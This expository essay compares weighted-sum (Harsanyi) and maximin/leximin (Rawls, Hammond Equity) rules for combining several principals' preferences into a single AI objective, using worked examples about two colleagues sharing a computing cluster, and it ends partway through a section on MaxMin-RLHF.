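# Weighted sums versus maximin: combining several principals' preferences into one AI objective

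## The problem, the rules and a worked example

An AI system often acts for several people or organisations at once. Two colleagues may share an assistant that books equipment for them, or a dozen firms may run a common delivery planner. These parties want different things, but the system can carry out only one option at a time, so its designers have to give it a single objective that ranks the options using everyone's preferences. Economists and philosophers worked on the same problem in social choice theory long before AI existed, with voters or citizens in place of users.

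Two answers have had the most influence. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under a few conditions, the objective must be a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. The other answer is to maximise the utility of whoever does worst. Economists drew this rule from the philosopher John Rawls's argument for judging institutions by how they treat the least advantaged. The rule has more than one version, and these can give different results in the same case.

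### Whom the system serves

A *principal* is a person, group or organisation on whose behalf the AI system acts. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates a decision to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager. Not everyone with a stake in the outcome is a principal. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, a model in a negotiation should be honest and considerate toward the other side but should not represent the other side's interests. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include the individuals a system affects as well as the users, designers and companies it works for. The difference matters because every rule below takes the list of principals as given.

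Laboratories' published documents handle conflicts between the parties mainly by ranking them. Anthropic puts its own guidelines above the instructions of operators (the businesses that build products on the model). In a genuine conflict between operator and user, it favors the operator, unless that would mean, for instance, actively harming users or keeping them from help they urgently need. OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026, and its ranking is similar. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

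A ranking of this kind resolves a clash between a developer and a user, but not one between parties of the same rank, such as two colleagues who share an assistant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual answer to that case "multi-principal alignment as preference aggregation", which means the system should do whatever best satisfies the principals' preferences taken together. The paper rejects this answer, but observes that applied training methods typically pool many people's preferences already, and pooling needs a formula, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

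### Prospects, utilities and expected utility

Suppose Ann and Bob both want a computing cluster overnight, and their shared assistant makes the booking. Some of its options are *prospects*, meaning that their results depend on which state of the world turns out to be true. If the assistant gives the cluster to the winner of a coin toss, the states are heads and tails, and Ann gets the whole night in one state and nothing in the other.

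A *utility function* represents one principal's preferences over prospects by giving each result a number. The principal prefers the prospect with the higher *expected utility*, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products.

The numbers come from choices between gambles. Say Ann could get the whole night, half of it, or nothing. Put nothing at 0 and the whole night at 4; both figures are arbitrary. Now offer her half the night for certain, or else a gamble that gives her the whole night with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise. With $q$ near 1 she takes the gamble, and with $q$ near 0 she takes the half. If she is indifferent at $q = 0.375$, then half the night must have the same expected utility as that gamble, which is $0.375 \times 4 = 1.5$. (Half a night is worth less to her than half of 4, perhaps because her job takes hours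 to set up.)

This procedure gives consistent answers only if Ann's preferences are orderly enough. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem identifies what is needed:

- she can compare any two prospects;
- her preferences do not run in a circle;
- if she prefers one result to a second and the second to a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one;
- if she prefers one prospect to another, she still does after someone mixes both, at the same odds, with the same third prospect.

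Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions has a utility function in the sense above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a function can capture everything a person values, and deny that a rational agent must have one. The rules below all assume that each principal has one.

The theorem fixes the function only up to the choice of zero and unit. If $u$ represents Ann's preferences, so does $a\,u + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Utilities of 0, 15 and 40 would describe her just as well as 0, 1.5 and 4, and so would 100, 101.5 and 104. The ratios between differences stay the same, so the step from nothing to half a night is always 0.375 of the step from nothing to a whole night.

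Ann's choices between gambles therefore cannot show whether her 4 is more or less than Bob's 4. A judgement that one principal's utility level, or gain, is larger than another's is an *interpersonal comparison*. Somebody has to make it using information beyond such choices, and the formulas below assume that somebody has.

### The rules

Write $u_i(x,s)$ for the utility that principal $i$ gets from option $x$ in state $s$, and $p(s)$ for the probability of that state. Principal $i$'s expected utility from $x$ is then

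$$U_i(x) = \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(x,s).$$

There is one $p$ here for everyone, the system included. Principals who disagreed about the facts would each need their own.

The *weighted-sum rule* selects the option with the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i\,U_i(x),$$

where each $w_i$ is a positive weight that stays fixed from one decision to the next. With equal weights, a gain of 1 for Ann makes up for a loss of 1 for Bob. If Ann's weight is twice Bob's, her gain of 1 makes up for his loss of 2.

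Maximin needs more care, because there are two places to look for the worst-off principal. *Ex-ante maximin* (from the Latin for "before the event") works out each principal's expected utility and selects the option whose lowest figure is highest:

$$\min_i U_i(x) = \min_i \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(x,s).$$

*Ex-post maximin* finds the lowest utility in each state of the world and selects the option with the highest expected value of that lowest utility:

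$$\sum_s p(s)\,\min_i u_i(x,s).$$

The two formulas apply the same operations in a different order. Ex-ante maximin averages each principal's utility over states and then takes the lowest average. Ex-post maximin takes the lowest utility in each state and then averages over states, so the worst-off principal may be Ann in one state and Bob in the next. For any given option, the ex-post score can never be higher than the ex-ante score, because the principal with the lowest expected utility gets at least the lowest utility in every state. The scores are equal when one principal does worst, or ties for worst, in every state with positive probability. The weighted sum has only one version, since summing over principals and then over states gives the same total as summing in the opposite order.

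*Leximin* is maximin with a tie-breaking rule. It sorts the principals' utilities under each option from lowest to highest, so that $U_{(1)}(x) \le U_{(2)}(x) \le \dots \le U_{(n)}(x)$, and prefers $x$ to $y$ if $U_{(k)}(x) > U_{(k)}(y)$ at the first position $k$ where the two lists differ. Between utilities of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 5), maximin is indifferent and leximin prefers the second. Leximin departs from maximin only when the lowest utilities tie, so it still prefers (1.01, 1.01) to (1, 1000). Applied to expected utilities, as here, it refines ex-ante maximin. The ex-post version compares the expected value of the lowest utility, then, if those tie, the expected value of the second-lowest, and so on.

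### Other rules called maximin

Decision theorists also use "maximin" for two other rules, both for a single person being cautious under uncertainty.

Maximin over states of the world, which the statistician Abraham Wald popularized, ignores probabilities and scores an option by its worst possible result, $\min_s u(x,s)$. Ex-post maximin looks similar but weighs each state by its probability. If an option gives every principal 10, except in a one-in-a-thousand state where everyone gets 0, its ex-post score is 9.99 and its score under Wald's rule is 0.

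The other is maximin over candidate probability distributions, or maxmin expected utility. It suits a decision-maker who cannot settle on a single $p$ and instead holds a set $P$ of distributions that all seem credible. The rule computes the expected utility of an option under each of them and keeps the lowest:

$$\min_{p \in P} \sum_s p(s)\,u(x,s).$$

If $P$ contains one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If $P$ contains every distribution, it becomes Wald's rule, because one of them puts all its probability on the worst state.

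Wald's rule and maxmin expected utility can disagree about Ann's own choice. She can have 1.5 for certain, or 4 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Wald's rule selects the certain option because the gamble's worst outcome is 0. If she thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the gamble's lowest expected utility is $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, so maxmin expected utility selects the gamble. If the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest expected utility falls to 1.2 and the rule selects the certain option. Both rules consider only Ann's utility. Maximin over principals concerns how utility is distributed among people, and from here on "maximin" alone refers to this rule.

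### Three conditions

Three conditions recur in disputes over which rule to use. The *ex-ante Pareto principle* requires the objective to prefer one option to another whenever the first gives every principal higher expected utility. *Statewise dominance* requires the objective to prefer one option to another before the state of the world is known if it ranks the first option's result higher in every state. *Update consistency* concerns plans that specify a choice for each thing the system might learn. It requires the objective to still recommend, after information arrives, the plan it selected beforehand.

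### The coin example

Ann and Bob's assistant has two options. Under option A, it tosses a fair coin and gives the whole night to Ann on heads and to Bob on tails. Under option B, it gives each of them half the night. Bob's utilities for the whole night, half the night and nothing are the same as Ann's. The example assumes that their scales are comparable, so 4 for Ann is as much as 4 for Bob.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
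|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, Ann | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Option A, Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Option B, Ann | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Option B, Bob | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each rule can score the options before or after the coin toss. Before the toss, heads and tails each have probability ½. After the toss, the assistant has seen the result but has not yet made the booking, so it can still let the result stand or split the night. The actual outcome now has probability 1, so each principal's expected utility is the utility that principal would get. If the coin landed heads, A gives Ann 4 and Bob 0. If it landed tails, A gives Ann 0 and Bob 4, and every score below stays the same.

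| Rule | A before | B before | Choice before | A after | B after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 4 | 3 | A | 4 | 3 | A |
| Ex-ante maximin | 2 | 1.5 | A | 0 | 1.5 | B |
| Ex-post maximin | 0 | 1.5 | B | 0 | 1.5 | B |

The equal-weight sum (each weight set to 1) gives option A a score of 4 both before the coin toss (2 + 2) and after it (4 + 0). Ex-ante maximin uses the lower of the two values, so its score for option A falls from 2 before the toss to 0 after it. Ex-post maximin scores option A at 0 from the start, because one principal gets 0 whichever way the coin lands.

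Leximin makes the same choices as the version of maximin it refines, because the lowest figures for A and B never tie. All six choices in the table would also stay the same if the value of half a night were changed from 1.5 to any other number above 0 and below 2, as long as it was the same for both principals.

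## The case for a weighted sum of expected utilities

The main argument for the weighted-sum rule is a theorem about unanimity from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem assumes that the principals and the objective all maximise expected utility, and that the objective is indifferent between two options whenever all the principals are. It follows that the objective is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, even though neither assumption involves adding utilities.

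### The aggregation theorem

Take a set of possible results, and consider every prospect that assigns probabilities to them. The theorem has four conditions:

- Each principal's preferences over these prospects meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so principal $i$ maximises an expected utility $U_i$.
- The group objective meets the same conditions, so it also maximises the expected value of some function. Call that expected value $G$.
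- The principals and the objective all use the same probabilities.
- If every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the objective. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that there are constants $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and $c$ such that, for every prospect $x$,

$$G(x) = w_1 U_1(x) + \dots + w_n U_n(x) + c.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every prospect, so it never affects a choice. The weights can have any sign at this stage.

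Pareto indifference requires the objective to rank two options equally whenever every principal is indifferent between them. If neither Ann nor Bob minds which of two identical machines runs a job, their assistant's objective must not favor either machine. Harsanyi wanted to exclude what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". The condition that the principals share the same probabilities also matters, because Mongin and Pivato show in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, the other requirements generally contradict one another.

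### A proof for Ann and Bob

The proof compares two prospects that give each principal the same expected utility. Ann and Bob do well in the same outcomes under one prospect and in different outcomes under the other. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses this idea to divide fruit between two people, and it works equally well for the computing cluster.

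| Result | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Value of $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann gets the whole night | 4 | 0 | $4w_A$ |
| Bob gets the whole night | 0 | 4 | $4w_B$ |
| Each gets half the night | 1.5 | 1.5 | to be found |

We can write the first three values of $G$ without assuming anything about adding. The zero of $G$ is arbitrary, so we can set $G$ to 0 when nobody uses the cluster. We then define $w_A$ as a quarter of the value of $G$ when Ann gets the whole night, and $w_B$ as a quarter of its value when Bob does.

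Now compare splitting the night with a lottery. The lottery gives the whole night to Ann with probability 0.375, to Bob with probability 0.375, and to nobody with probability 0.25. Ann's expected utility from it is $0.375 \times 4 = 1.5$, which is also what she gets from the split. The same goes for Bob. Both are indifferent, so the objective must be indifferent too. Since the objective maximises expected utility, its value for the lottery is the average of its values for the three results:

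$$G(\text{split}) = 0.375 \times 4w_A + 0.375 \times 4w_B + 0.25 \times 0 = 1.5w_A + 1.5w_B.$$

This is the weighted sum of Ann's 1.5 and Bob's 1.5.

The general case needs one more step, because a prospect may be too good to match with a lottery of this kind. Suppose prospect $x$ gives Ann an expected utility of $a$ and Bob $b$, neither of them negative. Choose a number $N$ that is at least 1 and large enough for $a/4N$ and $b/4N$ to add up to no more than 1. Then compare these two prospects:

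- $x$ with probability $1/N$, and otherwise nobody uses the cluster;
- the whole night for Ann with probability $a/4N$, the whole night for Bob with probability $b/4N$, and otherwise nobody uses the cluster.

Each gives Ann $a/N$ and Bob $b/N$, so the objective is indifferent between them, which means that

$$\frac{G(x)}{N} = \frac{a}{4N} \times 4w_A + \frac{b}{4N} \times 4w_B.$$

Multiplying by $N$ gives $G(x) = w_A a + w_B b$. If $a$ is negative, say $-2$, add a $2/4N$ chance of a whole night for Ann to the first prospect and leave her out of the second. Her expected utility is then 0 in both, and the same calculation gives $G(x) = -2w_A + w_B b$. (A larger $N$ makes room for the extra chance.)

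Each version of maximin therefore breaks one of the conditions. Ex-post maximin scores the split at 1.5 and the lottery at 0, although Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the two. Ex-ante maximin scores a fair coin toss for the whole night at 2, although it scores both possible results at 0. No objective that maximises expected utility can value a lottery above its best result.

The proof needs a way to benefit Ann without affecting Bob, and the reverse. Harsanyi's own proof needed a stronger assumption, that any result for one person can occur alongside any result for another. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he left this unstated until 1992. They consider it harmless in ethics, where one may use merely possible cases. The theorem also holds without it. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, call the original proof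 faulty and replace it with a general one. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives a short proof for a finite number of results. If $G$ were anything other than a weighted sum plus a constant, one could raise $G$ by shifting a little probability between results while leaving every principal's expected utility unchanged, which would violate Pareto indifference.

### What the theorem leaves open about the weights

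Pareto indifference is a weak condition. Even an objective that minimises the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities satisfies it, because the sum does not change when both are indifferent. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists what stronger conditions add. One condition requires the objective to rank one prospect at least as high as another whenever every principal finds it at least as good. Giving Ann the night is better for her than leaving the cluster idle and makes no difference to Bob, so $4w_A$ cannot be negative, and the same reasoning makes every weight non-negative. A stronger condition also requires the objective to strictly prefer a prospect that is better for at least one principal and worse for none. Then $4w_A$ must be positive, and so must every other weight.

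The ex-ante Pareto principle applies only when one prospect makes every principal strictly better off than another does. If at least one such pair of prospects exists, the principle guarantees that the weights are non-negative and not all zero. It still allows an assistant to serve Ann and give Bob a weight of zero.

The weights are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if for each principal there are two prospects between which only that principal has a preference. Without such prospects, different weights can describe the same objective. If Ann and Bob had identical utilities for everything, weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) would all produce the same ranking.

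Even unique weights depend on the units used for each person's utility. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by 10, we must divide her weight by 10 to keep the objective the same. Equal weights therefore show that an assistant treats Ann and Bob equally only if their utilities are already on a common scale.

The four conditions do not imply equal weights either. Equal weights require a further assumption, symmetry, which says that the objective would stay the same if Ann and Bob swapped utility functions. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, points out that one cannot state this assumption within the original theorem, which deals with a single list of utility functions and so has no swapped list for comparison. He instead considers a rule that produces an objective for every possible list. He requires the ranking of two prospects to depend only on the principals' utilities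 for those two, and proves that the weights must then be the same for every list. Adding symmetry makes the weights equal to one another. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, also reach the unweighted sum by combining symmetry with common probabilities and the Pareto principle, for objectives that depend only on the principals' expected utilities.

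These results have a drawback. If the weights stay fixed whatever the utility functions are, doubling every number in Ann's function doubles her influence, so the numbers must already express a comparison between people's utilities. Harsanyi sometimes simply chose utility scales that made the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato object that the theorem doesn't justify that choice.

### The impartial observer

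Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, which he first sketched in 1953. Imagine an observer who is about to become one of the $n$ principals, with an equal chance of being each. The observer will take on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi assumed that the observer maximises expected utility and, when imagining life as Ann, ranks prospects as Ann does. The observer's expected utility from prospect $x$ is then the average

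$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i(x).$$

In the coin example, such an observer prefers the toss to the split.

As Harsanyi recognised, the observer argument needs stronger assumptions than the aggregation theorem, whose assumptions he called "almost trivial". Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximin, denied that ignorance about who one will be justifies assigning equal probabilities. Mongin and Pivato add that if the observer gives up all personal preferences, it is hard to say whose judgement the result expresses. They also note that the weights of $1/n$ mean little by themselves, since anyone can change them by rescaling the utilities.

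### Randomised policies and the Polytope Lemma

Another argument for a weighted sum does not require the objective to maximise expected utility. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an AI system that chooses a policy, a complete plan for how to act on whatever it observes. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy gives one principal more expected utility without giving another less. Critch and Russell assume that the system can pick a policy at random at the start and follow it from then on. They prove in their Polytope Lemma that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with non-negative weights.

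We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. Giving Ann the night is the point (4, 0), giving it to Bob is (0, 4), and leaving the cluster idle is (0, 0). Randomising between two policies produces the points on the straight line between them, so the achievable points fill a triangle with these three corners. The Pareto-optimal ones lie on the edge from (4, 0) to (0, 4), where the two utilities add up to 4. Everything else in the triangle has a lower sum, so each policy on that edge maximises the equally weighted sum.

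With more policies the shape has more sides, but it remains convex, which means that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Because the shape is convex, one can draw a straight line through any Pareto-optimal point with the entire shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. With more than two principals, the line becomes a plane or, in higher dimensions, a hyperplane.

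Without randomisation, a Pareto-optimal option may not maximise any weighted sum of utilities. If the assistant could only give the night to Ann, give it to Bob or split it, the split would be Pareto-optimal, since each alternative is worse for one of them, but no weights would give it the highest score. With equal weights of 1, the split scores 3 and either alternative scores 4. With unequal weights, giving the night to the person with the larger weight scores highest. If the assistant can also toss a coin to decide who gets the night, each person has an expected utility of 2 instead of the 1.5 they get from the split, so the split is no longer Pareto-optimal.

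The lemma needs correcting, because a policy that maximises a weighted sum is certain to be Pareto-optimal only if all the weights are positive. If Bob's weight is zero, the utility pairs (4, 0) and (4, 1) for Ann and Bob have the same weighted sum, though the second is better for Bob and no worse for Ann.

This result is weaker than Harsanyi's theorem because the weights can change with the options available. Suppose that on a second night Bob has a smaller job, so the whole night is worth 2 to him and still 4 to Ann. If we ignore splitting, ex-ante maximin would give Ann the cluster with probability 1/3 and Bob with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 to each. That policy is Pareto-optimal, so it maximises a weighted sum, but Bob's weight has to be twice Ann's, whereas the weights were equal on the first night. An assistant could apply ex-ante maximin every night and always satisfy the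 lemma, but Harsanyi's theorem requires one set of weights for all prospects.

One argument for keeping the weights fixed is practical. Suppose each principal's utility for the two nights together is the sum of their utilities for each night. Applying ex-ante maximin one night at a time gives Ann and Bob $2 + 4/3$ each, or about 3.33. If the assistant gave Bob the first night and Ann the second, each would get 4. When the two nights form a single plan, the lemma applies to the whole plan, so the same weights have to cover both nights. Ex-ante maximin would also choose the plan that gives each of them 4, but only if the assistant applied it to both nights together.

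### How alignment writers use the theorem

Several writers on AI treat the weighted sum as the natural starting point. Hänni lists an AI agent acting for a collection of humans among the possible applications of Harsanyi's theorem, alongside a family and the European Union, but warns that it is often unclear whether the theorem applies. Critch and Russell cite Harsanyi for the claim that, when principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum. That summary is closer to their own lemma than to the 1955 theorem, because it omits the requirement that the objective itself maximise expected utility.

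*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses the theorem, with an added symmetry assumption, to argue that the reward function used to train a language model should match users' average utility. Developers usually fit a single reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers, and the paper shows that this function can fail to match the average. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer answer A to answer B, with utilities of 1 and 0, while the other 30% strongly dislike A, giving it −4 and B 0. A's average utility is −0.5, lower than B's 0. But the paper assumes that people's choices are partly random, and under that assumption A wins about 52% of comparisons, so a reward function fitted without regard to differences between users ranks A higher.

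Harsanyi's theorem only partly supports this target. It concerns preferences over gambles, whereas Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that their utilities describe definite outcomes. They also compare users by assuming that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, which gives all the utilities a common unit, but the theorem does not supply this assumption.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem more ambitiously, to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI built to serve humanity should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. The post replaces Pareto indifference with the ex-ante Pareto principle and the assumption that there are two options, $c$ and $d$, such that everyone prefers $c$ to $d$.

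These assumptions imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between $x$ and $y$. If we mix a small chance of $c$ into $x$ and the same chance of $d$ into $y$, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must too, however small the chance. It therefore cannot rank $y$ above $x$, since any such preference would outweigh a small enough chance of getting $c$ instead of $d$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ shows that it cannot rank $x$ above $y$ either.

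The post's main conclusion is that designers should not add a term for equality to the AI's objective, because the AI might then do something that everyone opposes. In the coin example, suppose the assistant adds up Ann's and Bob's utilities in each state and subtracts half the gap between them. The coin toss then scores $4 - 2 = 2$ and the split scores 3, so the assistant splits the night, although both principals have higher expected utility from the toss. If it subtracts the whole gap, the scores are 0 and 3, twice those of ex-post maximin, because for two people the sum minus the gap is always twice the lower utility.

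Commenters on the post mostly attacked its premises. One pointed out that it assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences, though an AI could create people or change what they want. Others noted that real people do not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Another wanted a guarantee that nobody would be worse off than if the AI had never existed, and imagined two parties fighting for control of the universe, each with a 30% chance of winning. If they want incompatible things, an AI with unequal weights gives the universe to one of them, and the other's chance falls from 30% to zero. With equal weights, the AI is indifferent between giving the universe to either party and tossing a coin.

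### Indifference to distribution

The last example illustrates the main objection to the weighted sum. With equal weights, utilities of (4, 0) are as good as (2, 2). If a whole night were worth 4.1 to Bob and 4 to Ann, the assistant would give Bob the cluster every time this choice came up. A principal who gained far more than anyone else from every resource would receive all of them. Philosophers call such a person a utility monster.

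Defenders reply that the utilities already reflect diminishing returns. Blackorby and colleagues write that a rule that ranks all distributions of a fixed total of utility equally may still rank equal incomes above unequal ones. If half a night were worth 3 to each principal instead of 1.5, splitting the night would produce a total of 6, against 4 for giving it all to one person. The LessWrong post makes the same case in terms of risk. Someone who would rather have half a night for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing must value the half at more than 2. If both principals have this preference, splitting the night produces a higher total than giving it all to one of them.

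This reply works for money and many other goods, but less well for the cluster, where half a night is worth less than half of a whole one. It also doesn't answer the original complaint about utility. Even after utilities account for all diminishing returns, a gain of 1 for someone at 100 still counts as much as the same gain for someone at 0. A defender can insist that this is correct, because a gain of 1 is by definition equally important to both. But the numbers come from choices between gambles, and the economist Amartya Sen questioned whether such numbers measure how well off people are.

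Another reply is to count fairness as part of the result. The philosopher John Broome, for example, treats unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Losing a fair coin toss and being passed over in favor of Bob would then be different results for Ann, even though she gets no computing time either way. If being passed over lowers her utility by 1, giving Bob the night outright produces utilities of −1 for Ann and 4 for Bob, a total of 3. The coin toss still has an expected total of 4, so it now has the higher equal-weight sum.

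Redescribing results in this way makes the theorem harder to apply. The theorem covers every assignment of probabilities to results, including one in which Ann is certain to lose a fair toss, and it is unclear what preferring or rejecting such a prospect would mean. The reply also depends on the principals caring how the assistant chooses between them. If Ann and Bob do not mind, its designers cannot make it prefer the coin toss on grounds of fairness without violating Pareto indifference.

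## The case for maximin

Under a weighted sum, large enough gains to some principals can justify a loss to another, even the one who already has the least. The best-known argument for refusing such trades is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999).

### Choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls imagines a group of people agreeing on the basic principles of their society. Each wants to advance their own interests, but nobody knows their own social position, wealth, talents, religion or aims, or even what kind of society it is. Rawls calls this lack of information the *veil of ignorance*.

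He argues that such people would start from equal shares, because nobody could expect more or would have reason to accept less. They would then allow inequalities that made everyone better off, such as higher pay that covers the cost of useful training. Those who gain least from an inequality have, "so to speak, a veto". This leads to the *difference principle*, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it.

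Rawls compares the difference principle to Wald's rule, which scores an option by its worst possible result. He writes that a person would choose the principle for a society in which an enemy was going to assign them their place. He doesn't recommend this much caution in general, but he thinks it is reasonable when people have no sound basis for probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and could end up with something intolerable if they took a chance. In his view, people behind the veil of ignorance are in that situation.

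Harsanyi gave his impartial observer an equal chance of being anyone in society. Rawls rejects these equal chances because they rest only on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when no evidence distinguishes them. He thinks people would give such probabilities little weight in a choice they had to justify to their descendants.

People must also be able to keep the agreement, and Rawls calls the difficulty of doing so the *strains of commitment*. People behind the veil get no second chance, so they should not agree to anything they could not accept if they turned out to be worst off. A society that maximises average utility may ask its poorest members to accept lower prospects throughout their lives because others gain more. Under the difference principle, they at least know that no alternative would have made the lowest position better.

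Only part of this case depends on Wald's rule. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the rule for uncertain choices and the principle of fair distribution "two very different things", and defends the principle without the rule. He later said that the appeal to uncertainty strongly supports equal basic liberties but gives little support to the difference principle.

### From institutions to AI objectives

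An AI objective that maximises the lowest utility extends Rawls's difference principle well beyond its original use. He applied the principle to a society's main institutions, and compared typical holders of social positions, not named individuals. He measured how well off they were by *primary goods*, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which he thought any rational person wants whatever their other aims.

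The choice of measure can change the result. Suppose we treat computing time as a primary good and count Ann's and Bob's hours instead of their utilities. The coin toss and the split both give each of them half a night on average. Ex-ante maximin then ranks the two equally, although it ranked the toss higher when we used utilities.

Primary goods make people easier to compare, but they leave out differences in need. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, gives the example of a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as anyone else. On the same income, this person is worse off than a healthy person. One could add health to the list of primary goods, but would then have to decide how to weigh health against money, which brings back the problem of comparing utilities.

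Rawls himself describes a case close to Ann and Bob's, in which a fixed stock of goods has to be divided among particular people with known desires, who neither produced the goods nor have prior claims to them. He writes that it is then natural to share the goods according to desires and needs, "or even to maximize the net balance of satisfaction". He calls this allocative justice and distinguishes it from his own subject. The description fits some shared assistants better than others, since colleagues who had paid for the cluster together would have prior claims to it.

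The economist Francis Edgeworth thought that self-interested people would accept a policy of maximizing total utility, because each of them would come out ahead over many decisions. Rawls replies that this requires the decisions to be small and largely independent, with benefits that even out over time. He argues that a society's basic institutions don't meet these conditions, though nightly bookings might. If Ann and Bob are equally likely to have the more valuable job on any given night, both do better in the long run when the assistant always favors the more valuable job. But if Bob's job is always more valuable, the benefits never even out, and Rawls's objection applies.

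### Hammond Equity and leximin

Another argument for putting the worst-off first needs no veil of ignorance. It relies on a condition from the economist Peter Hammond, now known as *Hammond Equity*. Suppose two options differ only for two principals, and one of these is worse off than the other under both options. If the two principals disagree about which option is better, the objective must rank the worse-off principal's choice at least as high. In symbols, if

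$$y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j$$

and every other principal has the same utility under $x$ and $y$, then $x$ is at least as good as $y$. The sizes of the gain and loss make no difference. Raising Ann from 0 to 1 is worth lowering Bob from 10 to 4.

Two more conditions complete the argument. *Anonymity* requires the objective to rank two options equally if they differ only in who has which utility, as when Ann and Bob swap theirs. The *strong Pareto principle* requires it to rank one option above another if the first is better for at least one principal and worse for none. An objective that meets all three conditions and ranks every list of utilities without cycles must be leximin.

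An example with a third principal, Cara, uses each condition once.

| | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Option Y | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The lowest utility is 1 under both options, so maximin is indifferent. Leximin prefers X because its second-lowest utility is 3 and Y's is 2. We can reach the same ranking from the conditions:

1. By anonymity, Y is exactly as good as (1, 2, 9), which swaps Ann's and Bob's utilities.
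2. By Hammond Equity, (1, 2.5, 4) is at least as good as (1, 2, 9), because Bob gains, Cara loses, and Bob is worse off than Cara in both.
3. By the strong Pareto principle, X, which is (1, 3, 4), is better than (1, 2.5, 4).

X is therefore better than Y, although Y has a total of 12 and X only 8.

The general proof follows the same steps. Anonymity lets us sort the utilities under each option from lowest to highest. If the sorted lists are identical, anonymity also makes the options equally good. Otherwise, let $x$ be the option with the higher utility at the first position where the lists differ, and let $y$ be the other. Wherever $y$ has the higher utility at a later position, we use Hammond Equity to lower it to $x$'s level, each time slightly raising the utility at the first differing position. We can keep these gains small enough that the utility there stays below its level in $x$.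 The resulting list is at least as good as $y$, and $x$ is better still by the strong Pareto principle.

Plain maximin satisfies anonymity and Hammond Equity but not the strong Pareto principle. Suppose Cara's software licence has expired, so she gets 0 tonight whatever the assistant does. Every option then has a lowest utility of 0, so maximin ranks letting Ann and Bob use the cluster equal to leaving it idle. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the next-lowest utilities, so it ranks splitting the night between Ann and Bob above leaving the cluster idle.

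Someone who rejects leximin will probably reject Hammond Equity too, since it already gives the worse-off of two people absolute priority. A milder condition would favor the worse-off person only if they gained at least as much as the other lost. The equal-weight sum satisfies that condition, so the condition could not lead to leximin. We may be able to tell who is worse off without being able to compare the sizes of gains and losses, which is one reason to ignore those sizes. Rawls counts this as an advantage of the difference principle, and Arrow agrees that the principle requires less knowledge than adding utilities.

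The derivation has no conditions about risk. Applying it to lists of expected utilities gives ex-ante leximin. A separate theorem that does include conditions about risk supports the ex-post version.

### Outvoted minorities and guaranteed floors

Alignment researchers took up maximin because minorities' preferences can be neglected when developers pool people's feedback. Suppose 90% of a model's users want brief answers and 10% need every step explained. Brief answers are worth 4 to each user in the majority and 0 to each user in the minority, while full explanations are worth 2 and 3 respectively. The average is 3.6 for brief answers and 2.1 for explanations, so a model trained to maximise average utility gives brief answers. Maximin selects explanations because their lowest value is 2, compared with 0 for brief answers. MaxMin-RLHF, a training method from 2024, applies maximin with groups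 of users as the principals.

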